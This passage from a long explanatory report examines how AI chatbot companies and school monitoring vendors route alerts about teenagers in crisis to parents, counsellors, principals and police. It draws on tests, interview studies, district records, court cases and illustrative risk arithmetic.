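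Four accounts are too few to show which explanation is right. If alerts had reached two of the four at random, the British and Irish pair would have come up one time in six. With two successes out of four, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 93%. The Institute's dozen accounts that produced no alerts are stronger evidence. A system that caught half of such cases would miss twelve in a row only once in 4,096 tries. But if only four of those accounts had been linked for long enough, it would miss all four once in 16 tries. These figures also assume that the accounts are independent, which is doubtful because the testers reused four characters.

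The tests show that a teenager can describe a crisis explicitly without a parent hearing about it, so parents with linked accounts can't assume that all is well because they haven't received an alert. The tests can't show how often this happens to real teenagers, who don't write like testers with a list of questions. A system that alerted every parent every day would have done very well in both tests, and neither organisation reports how many false alerts would have come from harmless accounts, such as that of a teenager writing a horror story.

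The testers also have interests. Oregon has sued OpenAI, and the Center for Countering Digital Harm says its earlier research is helping the state's case. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discloses funding from industry, including makers of products it evaluates, but says the Institute keeps full editorial independence. OpenAI could answer most of the open questions by publishing the number of linked accounts and alerts, and how long each alert took to arrive. An outside test with 100 accounts in each country would measure the success rate to within about ten percentage points.

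### What parents and experts want

An alert system needs a standard for what parents should hear about, even if it never misses a case. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 people in the US, five of them in a pilot. The eight parents and 13 experts with a background in developmental psychology in the main study read excerpts from young people's real conversations on Character.ai, an app for chatting with AI characters, and discussed what worried them and who should step in.

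Parents tended to judge single events, so they could rate a whole exchange as high risk because of one mention of suicide or one flirtatious line. Experts looked for patterns, such as repeated references to self-harm or growing dependence on the AI, and mostly wanted to involve parents only in a crisis. Many parents also wanted alerts about sex, drugs and bullying, and one wanted to hear about even the most minor exchanges.

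If the Institute is right that OpenAI's alerts depend on history, the system is closer to the experts' view than to the parents'. But most experts would not have waited weeks after an explicit statement about suicide. One said a chatbot company should report it just as a counsellor would. Another would respond to a passing mention by suggesting a hotline, and would tell the parents if the mentions became a pattern.

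Both groups wanted alerts to explain the context and advise parents on how to respond. They didn't want raw transcripts. One parent suggested weekly summaries and a colour code for how serious the risk was. Meta's expert tips meet part of this request, while the alerts that the Institute received from OpenAI didn't even give the time of the conversation.

The sample was small, and the researchers counted parents who were also experts as experts. The difference between the groups may therefore come from training, from the experts' work with troubled families, or from who volunteered. The researchers interviewed only adults about alerts. Eleven young people aged 13 to 21 donated their conversations, but the paper doesn't report whether they would want their parents to know.

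Professionals who work with vulnerable children also think the chatbot's own answer matters a lot. For *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026), most of them at Microsoft, interviewed 19 of these professionals, including social workers, therapists and psychologists. The researchers had an AI agent generate 100 scenarios and chose 12 messages from invented young people facing problems such as abuse, bullying or an eating disorder. Each practitioner saw two or three of these messages, each with two chatbot answers, and said whether the answers would leave the child better or worse off.

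The practitioners found that some answers that looked safe could do harm. They preferred answers that explained the risk, asked about the child's situation and directed the child to someone trustworthy. They thought a chatbot should lead to human support, not replace it. An alert also brings in a human, but the company picks that person, while the answers they preferred let the child decide whom to tell, if anyone.

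### When to tell a parent, by age and by risk

The strongest reason to tell parents is that late at night, nobody else can sit with their child, lock away the pills or drive to a hospital. Parents are also responsible for the child, and a teenager in a crisis may be unable to judge what help they need. The America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* argues that AI platforms give parents too few tools, and notes that some parents want strict controls while others only want to hear about self-harm or something equally serious. Letting families choose is sensible, but it lets the parent decide how much privacy the teenager has.

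Confidentiality matters because some teenagers tell the chatbot things only because their parents won't find out. Cha and colleagues cite research in which children held back sensitive information when nobody could assure them of confidentiality. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which 76% of children's reviews of parental control apps gave a single star. Unhappy children are more likely to write reviews, so the share of all child users who are unhappy is probably lower, but the complaints about damage to family relationships are still worth taking seriously. One expert interviewed by Yu and colleagues thought that no young person would willingly use a service that logged every conversation for parents.

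Teenagers who object to alerts can also avoid them easily. The Institute's testers registered some accounts as adults, and ChatGPT never switched them to the teen version, even after the testers wrote that they were 13. Alerting parents to every sad remark could therefore push teenagers to adult accounts, which lack the alerts and the other protections for their age. Schenck similarly worries that Google's banner might stop teenagers from writing about their mental health at all. Hiding the alerts from teenagers would be worse, since they would feel deceived when they found out.

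The following table is a proposal that weighs these arguments by age and risk. A "safe parent" is one the company has no reason to suspect of abuse.

| What the teenager writes about | Aged 13 to 15 | Aged 16 or 17 |
|---|---|---|
| A plan or intention to die | Alert a safe parent at once | Alert a safe parent at once |
| Self-harm without wanting to die | Tell the teenager, then alert a safe parent | Offer a counsellor or helpline, and alert a safe parent if it continues or gets worse |
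| Disordered eating | Tell the teenager, then alert a safe parent | As for self-harm, but alert at once if there are signs such as fainting |
| Sadness, loneliness or arguments at home | No alert | No alert |
| Sexuality or gender | No alert | No alert |
| Pregnancy | No alert to parents; suggest a clinic and check for abuse | No alert to parents; suggest a clinic |
| Abuse by a parent | Never alert that parent | Never alert that parent |

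The two age groups differ mainly in the middle rows. A 17-year-old can usually get to an appointment alone and will soon be an adult, so offering help directly has a fair chance of working, whereas a 13-year-old often needs a parent even to see a doctor. An intention to die gets the same response at both ages because waiting could be fatal. Some 15-year-olds are more mature than some 17-year-olds, but a company can do little to account for this because it often knows only the age someone typed at registration.

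### When the parent may be the danger

No company can be certain that a parent is safe, so it has to decide how much risk to accept. Let q be the chance that the parent who gets the alert is abusive. Let G be the good that an alert does with a safe parent and L the loss it causes with an abusive one. Assuming the flag is right, the expected value of the alert is

(1 − q)G − qL

and it is positive when

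q < G / (G + L)

With G at 10 and L at 30, the alert does net harm once the chance of abuse passes 10/40, or 25%. If the alert might save a life, so that G is 100, the threshold rises to 77%. If the flag is wrong, the alert does no good, but an abusive parent can still react violently to it.

For most families q is probably well below 25%, although abuse makes self-harm more likely, so abuse will be more common among teenagers with flagged chats than among teenagers in general. An accusation raises the estimate sharply. Suppose, again for illustration, that 1,000 teenagers have correct flags and linked parents, and that 100 of those parents are abusive. Of the teenagers with abusive parents, 40 mention the abuse in the flagged chat. Another 18 teenagers, whose parents are safe, write something about them that a reviewer mistakes for an accusation. Reviewers therefore treat 58 parents as accused,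 of whom 40, or 69%, are abusive. Of the other 942 parents, 60 are abusive, or about 6%.

| Policy | Safe parents alerted | Abusive parents alerted | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert every parent | 900 | 100 | 9,000 − 3,000 = 6,000 |
| Send no alert after an accusation | 882 | 60 | 8,820 − 1,800 = 7,020 |
| After an accusation, alert another adult instead | 882 | 60 | 7,020 + 58 × 6 = 7,368 |

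The last row assumes that an alert to another adult is worth 6, whether or not the parent is abusive. An alternative like this also lowers the threshold for the parent, because the company no longer has to choose between the parent and silence. If A is the value of alerting the other adult, the parent is the better choice only when

q < (G − A) / (G + L)

If A is 6, that is 4/40, or 10%. A company with a good second recipient should therefore stop alerting the parent on much weaker suspicion than a company without one.

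Under all three policies, alerts go to the abusive parents of at least 60 teenagers who never mentioned the abuse. The chatbot could identify some of these teenagers by asking whether it would be safe for the parent to know. Some teenagers with kind parents would say no out of embarrassment, or would invent an accusation. If the alert then went to another adult, these teenagers would still get help, and they would have less reason to lie than if an accusation stopped every alert.

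In the Institute's test, the invented 14-year-old who asked for a plan to end her life had an abusive father, and one of the testers' messages warned that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The Institute counted the missing alert as a failure, as it did in the other cases. It was right that she could have died if nobody was told, but alerting her father might have been just as dangerous, so the alert should have gone to someone else.

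### Who else could receive the report

The 16-year-old who writes that she cuts herself and that her father hits her could have written this on her own ChatGPT account, with her father as the linked parent. There would then be no school counsellor to receive the alert, and the company would have to find a recipient other than her father.

The girl's aunt or older brother might reach her within the hour and take her to their own home. The company doesn't know which relatives she trusts, so she would have to name one in advance, as adults can. A relative may also confront the father or tell him what she wrote. Reporting to her mother could be risky too, because her mother lives in the same house as him, may be afraid of him herself, and may leave her phone where he can read it.

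A counsellor is trained for this conversation and less likely to tell the father. But a consumer chatbot's maker usually doesn't know which school a user attends, and a message sent to a school's general address could be read by anyone. The company could instead ask the student whether she wants to write to her counsellor and help her do it, without sending a report.

Of the possible recipients, only a child protection service can investigate the father and, if necessary, have her moved somewhere safe. A report to the service is also the hardest to undo, because she can't call off an official inquiry by saying she was exaggerating. A trained reviewer should therefore read the conversation first and report specific accounts of violence or sexual abuse, such as being hit with a belt on Sunday. A complaint that her father yelled at her isn't enough. Investigators may come to her home within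 a day or two, so the company should tell her before it reports, unless this would put her in more danger.

A helpline lets a teenager speak to a trained person and decide how much to tell them. It suits doubtful cases, but it does nothing if she doesn't call. It also depends on the chatbot mentioning it, and the Institute found that ChatGPT's teen version missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the psychiatrists considered warranted. If her father is attacking her now, or she is about to kill herself, only an emergency service is fast enough.

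If a teenager has reported both abuse and cutting, the company should first find out whether she is safe tonight, then offer the helpline and have a reviewer decide whether to report to child protection. It should also block later alerts to her father, because next week she might mention only the cutting, which could otherwise trigger an alert to him. He is unlikely to notice the block, since most parents with linked accounts get no alerts for months anyway. But OpenAI notifies him if she ends the link herself, and a teenager who has reported abuse should be able to end it without that notice.

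The violence notices create a harder case. Suppose a 15-year-old boy writes that he will stab his father the next time his father hits his mother, and OpenAI bans the account. The father is a possible victim with a strong claim to a warning, but he is also the person the boy accuses. If he receives a notice that the account was banned for violence, he may beat the boy and provoke the attack the boy threatened. Without relying on the father to pass on the warning, OpenAI could report directly to child protection, which could deal with both dangers, or to the police, who would be the better recipient if an attack seemed close.

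### Sexuality, pregnancy and abuse outside the family

None of the companies' announced triggers covers sexuality, so a boy who asks ChatGPT whether he is gay shouldn't cause an alert. But an alert about something else could reveal his sexuality. Suppose he writes that he wants to die because his parents would throw him out if they knew. He needs help at once, and his parents may love him more than he thinks, but an alert that gives the reason for his despair could lead them to throw him out. School monitoring software has already exposed some students' sexuality to their families in this way.

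The parents in Yu and colleagues' study wanted to know what the chat was about, but in this case the company should not tell them that. It can alert them that he may be thinking of suicide, ask them to stay with him and keep medicines out of reach, and advise them not to demand an explanation tonight. If he has described a specific threat from them, such as a beating when his brother came out, the company should no longer count them as safe parents and should alert someone else. Summaries are also risky because they could reveal his secret. Meta already shows supervising parents the topics their teenager discusses with its AI, and a specific enough topic label could give the secret away without any alert.

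Several of the parents interviewed worried that AI characters would undermine the values they taught at home, particularly about casual sex. Parents have a legitimate interest in raising their children by those values, and limits on what a chatbot may say to a 13-year-old can serve that interest. Reporting the child's questions to parents is harder to justify, because a teenager who can't ask a chatbot about contraception may ask nobody. One expert suggested that the AI ask "What does your family think?", which lets the teenager decide what to do about their parents' views.

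Pregnancy is more urgent, because a girl's choices narrow within weeks and she needs medical care whatever she decides. She should get to a clinic quickly, and many girls would do well to bring a parent. But she can judge better than a company whether her parents would help her, punish her or force a decision on her. Where a minor may lawfully consent to the care alone, alerting her parents would also undo the confidentiality that HIPAA gives her at the clinic. If she is 13, a reviewer should consider whether somebody abused her, and a report to child protection may then be right even though an alert to her parents is not.

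When the abuser is a coach, a neighbour or a stranger online, a safe parent is usually the best person to tell, because the parent can end the contact that day and go to the police with the child. A teenager may fear that her parents will blame her. It helps if she can tell them herself, with the chatbot suggesting how to begin, but the company shouldn't wait long for this if she is due to see the abuser again the next day. The reviewer should also check who the abuser is, since "Dave" could be a football coach or her mother's boyfriend. If he is the boyfriend, an alert to her mother may reach him too.

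## Reporting to schools

A school counsellor can help a teenager whose parents are part of the danger, and can usually see the student in person the next morning. Most alerts to schools come from software the school has bought, so the school decides which staff receive them. Some districts send alerts to a counsellor and others to a principal or a sheriff's deputy, and the same message can lead to a quiet talk or an arrest depending on the district.

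### Classroom chatbots and monitoring software

Schools can give students a chatbot built for the classroom, such as SchoolAI, MagicSchool or Khan Academy's Khanmigo. According to SchoolAI's *Trust & Safety*, teachers can read every conversation their students have with its chatbot. When a student writes something concerning, SchoolAI also alerts staff in real time, and the district decides who gets the alert, how and when.

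Even if a district sends these alerts only to counsellors, teachers can therefore still read the student's words by opening the same transcript. The role table proposed for schools would show teachers none of the text. But teachers need to see how a class is using a chatbot for an essay, so a sensible compromise would be for the software to hide a chat from them once it raises a safety flag. Two primary school teachers interviewed for *MinorBench* (2025), a test of chatbots' safety for children, agreed that nobody could check every student's chats by hand. Teachers in *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026), a study of how teachers set up classroom chatbots, wanted urgent flags and summaries, and the option to open a particular chat when a flag came up. One cautioned that parents might not want a teacher watching their child all the time.

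Monitoring software covers what students write elsewhere on a school account or laptop. Gaggle, GoGuardian, Lightspeed Alert, Securly and similar products scan some mix of emails, documents, web searches and chats with outside bots such as ChatGPT. Staff normally see only what the software flags. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 such companies and found that 12 monitored students around the clock. Ten used AI to flag activity, but only six reported having human reviewers. Two offered to respond to crises themselves, including by contacting the police at their own discretion. These figures come from the companies' own descriptions, so some may do more or less than they advertise.

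Half of the 14 companies get their data through the student's school account, so they can monitor the student on a private computer too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says that if a family shares a computer and the child's school account is still signed in, the software can also read a parent's web searches.

### From a flag to someone's phone

Suppose that at 11 pm on 27 December, a 15-year-old writes in a school document that this is his last night. If his school uses Gaggle, an algorithm flags the sentence and sends a screenshot to the company's reviewers. A reviewer who thinks it may be serious alerts the school. If the danger looks imminent, Gaggle phones school officials, and in rare cases where nobody answers, it may ask the police to check on the student. An investigation by the Associated Press and *The Seattle Times*, also published by The Hechinger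 Report, describes this process.

On a school day, somebody would probably answer. During the Christmas holidays, the assistant principal may be abroad and the counsellor asleep. If each person on the contact list has a 60% chance of answering at night, nobody will answer 16% of the time with two people on the list, and less than 3% of the time with four. In practice, adding people helps less than this because school staff all take the same holidays, so a district can only rely on its list if somebody on it is on duty.

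When nobody at the school answers, the report goes to the police, even if the school never chose them as a recipient. That is much better than telling no one if a boy may be about to die, but it is harder to defend if he only made an ambiguous remark. The officers also need to know that he is a danger to himself and not to them. In *What Do We Know About the Edtech Services That Watch Students?* (Mollenkamp, 2025), Jim Siegl of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, warns that districts that don't read the contract carefully may unknowingly authorise a vendor to give student data to the police.

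Police involvement after school hours may be fairly common. In a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that studies technology and civil rights, 53% of special education teachers and 46% of teachers in Title I schools, which serve many low-income families, said that monitoring data went to law enforcement after hours. LAist, which reported these figures, also describes a mother who told CDT that the police heard about a flag on her child's device before she did. Teachers may not know exactly who received which data, but they would have little reason to invent such reports.

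### What the Vancouver files exposed

Gaggle lets contacts open the screenshots without logging in because they often read alerts on their phones late at night. When reporters asked the school district in Vancouver, Washington, for records about its monitoring, officials accidentally sent them working links to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. The files had no password, and many showed students' names next to what they had written about depression, addiction or suicide. They included poems, college essays, role-play with AI chatbots, and an online diary in which a gay teenager described homophobic parents.

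The district apologised. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours, but it leaves the links open until then so that contacts can respond quickly. During that time, a contact can forward an open link to any number of people. Requiring a login from the start would add little delay, because a phone can unlock an app with a fingerprint in a second or two. Alternatively, the message could give the student's name and the kind of danger, which is enough to start making calls, and keep the screenshot behind a login.

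At least six of the students in the files had written about being gay or transgender or about struggling with their gender, so the alerts may have revealed this to staff. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had outed a student to an unsupportive family. A graduate said that a teacher there had promised confidentiality for an assignment on mental health without knowing that the school was testing Gaggle. The software flagged what a classmate wrote, and school officials read it. Most staff in Durham's surveys found Gaggle helpful, but the board stopped using it in 2023 because of the risk to students and to their trust in adults.

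That year Gaggle also stopped flagging words such as "gay" and "lesbian", according to Mollenkamp. The change prevents alerts triggered by those words alone, but it doesn't help a student who writes about self-harm and sexuality in the same diary entry, because the screenshot shows both. The vendor's reviewer could black out what the counsellor doesn't need, and the counsellor can tell parents about the danger without giving the reason for it.

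### How many alerts are real

Many of Vancouver's alerts concerned serious problems, but others concerned a goofy chat between friends or an essay about the importance of consent. The clearest figures on false alarms come from the Associated Press's analysis of records from Lawrence, Kansas. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that school officials there judged almost two-thirds of the alerts to be non-issues, and that more than 200 came from homework. The table includes two more districts that use Gaggle.

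| District | Period | Alerts | What is known about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver, Washington | October 2023 to October 2024 | Nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of enrolment | Many serious, many false; no count of either |
| Lawrence, Kansas | Ten months | More than 1,200 | Almost two-thirds non-issues |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | School year 2023–24 | Close to 1,000 | 281 about suicide, 168 about harassment |
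| Polk County, Florida | Four years | Nearly 500 | 72 cases of involuntary hospitalisation |

In Lawrence, slightly more than a third of alerts were real. Under the illustrative thresholds of 10% for telling a counsellor and 70% for telling the police, that would justify a conversation with a counsellor, but sending every alert to an officer would do more harm than good.

The number of alerts is a poor measure of how troubled a district's students are. Polk County has more than 100,000 students, and its alerts come to roughly one a year for every 800 of them. In Vancouver, Washington, one in ten students was the subject of an alert within a year. Vancouver's students are surely not 80 times more likely to be in danger. The districts may have chosen different settings, and Polk's figure covers only the alerts its school safety programme received. At Vancouver's arts school the share was about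 one in four, perhaps because students there write more fiction.

Securly has published the largest set of figures on chatbots. Klein (2026), in *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology*, describes the company's analysis of almost 1.2 million interactions in more than 1,300 districts between December 2025 and February 2026. About one in five broke the district's rules, nearly always because a student wanted the AI to do the schoolwork. In those cases, the system steers the chatbot's answer away from the request. Securly rated 2% of interactions, or more than 24,000, as possible signs of violence, bullying or self-harm, compared with 0.4% of web searches.

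That averages between one and two alarming interactions a week per district, which a counselling team could handle if they were spread evenly. But Securly counted what its system flagged, and nobody has reported how many of those students were in danger. Its chief executive also said the company had refined its search flags over many years, while its work on AI chats was brand new, so the higher rate for chats may partly reflect a less accurate classifier. Two cases do look real. One student asked a chatbot to help write an email telling their mother about suicidal thoughts, and another moved from searches about nerves in the arm to asking an AI how to die. Securly revealed both students' identities to their districts.

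In figures Lightspeed also published, Character.ai accounted for 45.9% of problematic conversations and ChatGPT for 37%, according to Gizmodo's *Monitoring Students’ Chatbot Conversations Is Big Business Now*. These shares don't show which chatbot is riskier for a student to use, because they don't account for how many conversations students had with each.

### Whether alerts prevent harm

Gaggle has told school districts that it saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023. EFF objects that the company designed the measure itself, and rough arithmetic also makes the number hard to believe. Between 2,000 and 2,500 Americans of school age die by suicide in a typical year. Gaggle covers about 6 million of the country's roughly 54 million schoolchildren, so one would expect about 250 of those deaths among its students. Its claim amounts to around 1,000 lives saved a year. For that to be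 true, its students would have to be several times more likely than others to die by suicide if Gaggle weren't monitoring them. More plausibly, the 5,790 were students in some danger, most of whom would have survived without Gaggle.

Independent researchers have found hardly any evidence on whether the software saves lives. A 2023 study by the research organisation RAND found only "scant evidence" of benefits or risks, and The Hechinger Report's investigation found no independent research showing that monitoring measurably reduces suicide or violence. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* used data from Bark, another monitoring company, to examine which online experiences precede suicidal behaviour. Such research can help a vendor choose whom to flag, but it can't show whether an alert helped the student.

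A school district can't tell from its own experience whether the software prevents suicides. A district of Vancouver's size would have about one suicide a year on average, and by chance alone would have none in about 40% of years. A trial would need more than 8 million students in each group for a year to have a good chance of detecting a 20% fall in suicides. Researchers could more realistically have districts introduce the software in a random order and measure emergency hospital visits for self-harm, which are far more common than suicides.

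Individual cases suggest that alerts can help. A counsellor in Vancouver said that families often don't know about a child's distress until the school calls, and that Gaggle is good at catching self-harm. In the Highline district near Seattle, a middle school student who may have been a victim of trafficking wrote to staff through the monitored account, knowing that somebody would read it. But the student chose to confide in a person, and a direct message to that person might have worked as well.

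Schools also need staff to act on alerts. Vancouver's latest three-year contract cost $328,036, about $5 per student a year and roughly as much as one extra counsellor. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the RAND study, argues that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school that has too few counsellors. Owasso received 168 alerts about harassment in the school year when Nex Benedict, a nonbinary teenager there, died by suicide after relentless bullying. Federal investigators later found that the district had shown "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment, so its staff evidently had enough information from families without the software.

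### An arrest over a joke in Tennessee

In August 2023, a 13-year-old at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee joked about killing all Mexicans while chatting with friends through her school email account. Her friends had been teasing her about her tan and calling her Mexican, which she isn't, and she made the joke when one of them asked about her plans for Thursday. Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her before the morning was over.

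Officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell. According to her parents' lawsuit, nobody let them talk to her until the next day, and she thought they had stayed away because they hated her. A court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychological evaluation. Two years later, her mother said the girl was doing better but was still terrified of meeting one of the officers.

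Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school system had misused the product, which is meant to catch early warning signs before a problem reaches the police. He wished the school had treated the joke as a "teachable moment". He has a point, since the school's staff could have read the teasing that came before the joke. But a vendor that sends a shocking sentence to a school can foresee that some schools will call the police.

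Tennessee law also left the school with less choice than Patterson implied. A 2023 statute requires any threat of mass violence against a school to be reported to law enforcement immediately. The student's message named no school and answered a friend's teasing, so a careful reader could have concluded that it wasn't such a threat. The school system hasn't explained whether anyone considered that. Other students in the state have faced charges that didn't result from monitoring software. ProPublica describes a 16-year-old who was expelled and charged over a video, although the school acknowledged that he meant it as a private joke. Better routing therefore wouldn't have prevented every such arrest, but it would at least have given someone the whole conversation to read before the police came.

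### The Lawrence lawsuit

Lawrence began scanning its students' school accounts with Gaggle in November 2023 under a contract worth $162,000. The software soon flagged pictures from a photography class as nudity and deleted them from students' accounts. The principal's office called the students in, but administrators couldn't see the images either. Students who had backups on their own devices showed it was a false alarm.

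Student journalists objected that administrators could read their notes and unpublished work. The district agreed in 2024 to exempt them, but the students say it never honoured the agreement. On 1 August 2025, nine current and former students sued in federal court, alleging unreasonable searches and violations of free speech. According to The Budget (2025), the student newspaper at Lawrence High School, the complaint describes round-the-clock scanning of students who are not suspected of anything, with Gaggle's contractors reading flagged material first. *Lawrence schools no longer using Gaggle* (Dunn, 2025) reports that the complaint also alleges that Gaggle intercepts students' appeals for help to teachers and other trusted adults. If so, the software could undermine its own purpose, since a student who has chosen to confide in a teacher may not want a stranger and an administrator to read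 the message.

That autumn the district replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, without a board vote or an announcement. The change became public only when the district's lawyers argued that it should end the lawsuit. Judge Kathryn Vratil disagreed in April 2026 because the district was still doing what the students had challenged. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs* reports that she let the constitutional claims against the district continue but dismissed the claims of students who had graduated and removed the school board and two administrators as defendants.

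She also ruled that the district had broken the Kansas Open Records Act. Student journalists had asked for documents about the switch, waited for months, and been told to expect a bill of almost $13,000. The superintendent testified that she had worried about student privacy, the unusual breadth of the requests and their effect on the lawsuit. In June, Vratil found that the district hadn't acted in good faith, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students*. The law would have let the district redact sensitive details or explain why the work was too burdensome, but it did neither in time. In July she ordered the district to pay $112,425 in fees and $1,055 in costs, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees*.

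No court has yet ruled on whether the monitoring itself is constitutional. The jury trial is due to begin on 4 January 2027, and *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) described the case as ongoing at the end of September. The district argues that it needs such software to comply with the Children's Internet Protection Act. Lightspeed told *Teen Vogue* that the Act requires monitoring, according to an article on the website of the Knight Institute, which campaigns for free speech. O'Daffer and colleagues distinguish the web filters that the Act mandates from this software, which links flagged words to a named student and passes them to staff. A district can therefore meet the Act's filtering requirement without sending a student's diary to the principal.

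### Who should get the alert first

Each possible first recipient is right for some alerts. The table lists the alerts each one suits best and the signs that a district has chosen badly.

| First recipient | Best suited to | Signs of a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Trouble with schoolwork, a quarrel in class | Alerts go unread during lessons; the student's treatment in class changes |
| Counsellor | Self-harm, abuse, eating disorders | Alerts wait until Monday; students without alerts can't get an appointment |
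| Principal | Threats that may require action across the school | Suspensions over jokes, stories or distress |
| School police officer | A weapon or an attack that seems close | Arrests where nobody was in danger; students in crisis leave in a patrol car |
| Parent | Danger tonight while the student is at home | Students punished or outed at home; students stop using school accounts |

A teacher knows whether a flagged message is typical of how a student writes, and may be in the same room when the alert arrives. She is also teaching 25 other children and can't keep checking her phone. CDT's research found that teachers bear much of the responsibility for monitoring but lack training for it, according to THE Journal's *Nonprofit Groups Say ED Must Address Inequitable Harms* (2022). It's better to ask the teacher about the student than to make her responsible for the alert.

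The counsellor is the best default. Her job is to look after the student, and she has little power to punish. One counsellor in Vancouver pointed out that even a false alarm gives her a reason to meet a student she hadn't met before. Another counsellor there received only three or four alerts a month, and the district contacted parents straight away in about half of those cases. So counsellors can decide case by case whether to call home. But a school may have one counsellor for several hundred students, and she isn't at work for most of the week's hours.

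Principals can quickly call in other staff or close a building, and someone always fills in when they are away. They also decide on punishments, so they can easily treat a cry for help as a breach of the rules. *Public Schools’ Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026) describes a student in Marana, Arizona, who was drafting an email at home about a bad grade. He typed a joke about shooting up the school unless the grade improved, read it aloud to his mother and deleted it. Monitoring software had captured the text, and the principal phoned within an hour. His mother explained that it was a joke, but the school suspended him despite his clean record, and the family's lawsuit is before a state court. The principal had a duty to take the words seriously enough to phone, but the call should have settled the matter.

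Surveys suggest that punishment is common. CDT found in 2022 that schools used monitoring for discipline more often than for safety, and CDT (2023) called discipline, outing and contact with the police "still regular outcomes". Students with disabilities and LGBTQ students were more likely to report being disciplined. LAist reports that schools sometimes punish students for how they react to being flagged, and a student in distress may well react angrily. CDT criticizes the industry, but its survey samples are large. CDT reports surveying 806 teachers, 1,018 parents and 1,030 students in 2025.

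It makes sense to send alerts to a police officer first when minutes may decide whether someone gets shot. According to FOX 35's *2 Florida students accused of school threats blamed them on bullying*, a 15-year-old in Volusia County, Florida, typed on a school laptop that he would bring a gun and shoot another student. Gaggle immediately notified the deputy stationed at the school, who could act before the boy boarded the bus home. Few parents of a threatened student would want the alert to wait for a counsellor. But this arrangement also sends officers the doubtful cases. In the same county, a 13-year-old was arrested after allegedly asking ChatGPT how to kill a friend, according to Firstpost's *13-year-old US student arrested after asking ChatGPT ‘how to kill my friend’* (2025). The question could have been a plan or a joke, and a counsellor could probably have found out which in ten minutes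 while an officer waited outside.

Officers are a worse choice for reports of self-harm. In Polk County, about 72 alerts led to involuntary hospitalisation under a Florida law for people who may hurt themselves or others. Some of those students may be alive because of it, but a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center said that many children remember such an examination as traumatic. A counsellor might have persuaded some of the students to accept help voluntarily. KTVZ's *ChatGPT is landing kids in the principal's office* reports that more than a third of teachers in an earlier CDT survey knew a student whom the police had contacted because of online monitoring. The share of students contacted may be lower, since several teachers may know about the same student.

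Telling a parent first works best at night, for the same reasons that apply to alerts from consumer chatbots. School staff, unlike an AI company, may already know that a home is unsafe, so a person at the school should decide whether to tell a parent, rather than software. One Vancouver student searched for "Why does my boyfriend hit me?", and an automatic message to her parents could have revealed a relationship she had good reason to hide.

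Students may respond to monitoring by writing elsewhere, whoever receives the alerts. Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, stopped looking up anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period, once she learned about Gaggle. EFF advises students to treat every school device as a spying tool and to keep private matters on their own phones. Students who own no other device can't follow that advice, so poorer students end up with less privacy. A fall in alerts might therefore mean that fewer students are in trouble, or that students in trouble have switched to ChatGPT on a private phone. To help tell the difference, a district could anonymously survey students about whether they would write about a problem on a school account.

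### What to write into the contact list and the contract

If a school lists only one contact, that person receives every alert. The school could instead sort alerts by danger and time of day. The person on call could be a counsellor from any school in the district, with a second counsellor as backup.

| Alert | School hours | Nights, weekends and holidays |
|---|---|---|
| The student may die soon | Counsellor, who stays with the student | Person on call, who phones a safe parent, or emergency services if no one can reach the student |
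| Self-harm without immediate danger | Counsellor | Person on call, who decides whether it can wait |
| Abuse at home | Counsellor, who reports it as the law requires | Person on call, who contacts child protection and not the accused parent |
| A specific threat to others, or a weapon | Principal and school police officer together | Person on call and the police |
| A violent joke or story | Counsellor, who reads the surrounding text | Next school day |
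| Cheating or swearing | Teacher | Next school day |

In a state like Tennessee, the list should also name the person who decides whether a message is a threat the law requires the school to report. That person should read the whole exchange before deciding. Otherwise staff may assume that any message containing the word "kill" has to go to the police.

The list also needs someone from the IT department. School Security Leadership's *How Schools Can Identify and Respond to Online Safety Concerns* (2026) points out that a screenshot doesn't prove who wrote the words in it. Another student may have taken over the account. IT staff can check when and where someone signed in without reading the text. In an emergency, the counsellor should find the student before working out who wrote the words.

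Districts should send test alerts to the list of recipients, including one on a holiday night, and record how long a person takes to answer. They should also count how often real alerts lead to counselling, discipline or other outcomes. If most students flagged for self-harm get a counselling appointment within a day, the routing is probably working. If many are suspended, the district should change the first recipient.

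The contract should allow the vendor to call the police only if it believes someone is in imminent danger and has tried to reach everyone on the list. The vendor should then have to tell the officers what the student wrote and inform the district at once. The district should also require a trained person to read each flag before an alert goes out, because more than half of the companies that O'Daffer and colleagues examined don't advertise human review. Every few months, the vendor should report how many flags its reviewers dismissed and how long each step took. The district can add how many alerts turned out to be false.

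Viewing screenshots should require a login from the start, and the contract should set a date for deleting them. If the vendor removes a student's file, it should keep a copy that the student can use to contest the decision. Lawrence's photography students could contest removals only because they had made their own copies. The contract should also ban using alerts for other purposes, including immigration enforcement.

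Text that a student typed and deleted is a harder case. The Marana student's deleted joke harmed nobody, but a suicidal student may delete a sentence that could have saved her if someone had read it. A district could let the software flag deleted text about self-harm for the counsellor and forbid any punishment based on it. The software could also send deleted threats to the counsellor, who would involve the police only if she found a reason to believe a threat.

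The board should vote in public on the contract and any change of vendor. It should also tell students and parents what the software scans, during what hours, and who reads the alerts. Some students will then avoid school accounts, as Zoe Reiland did. Others, like the student in Highline, may write there because they know an adult will see it.

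## Reporting to employers

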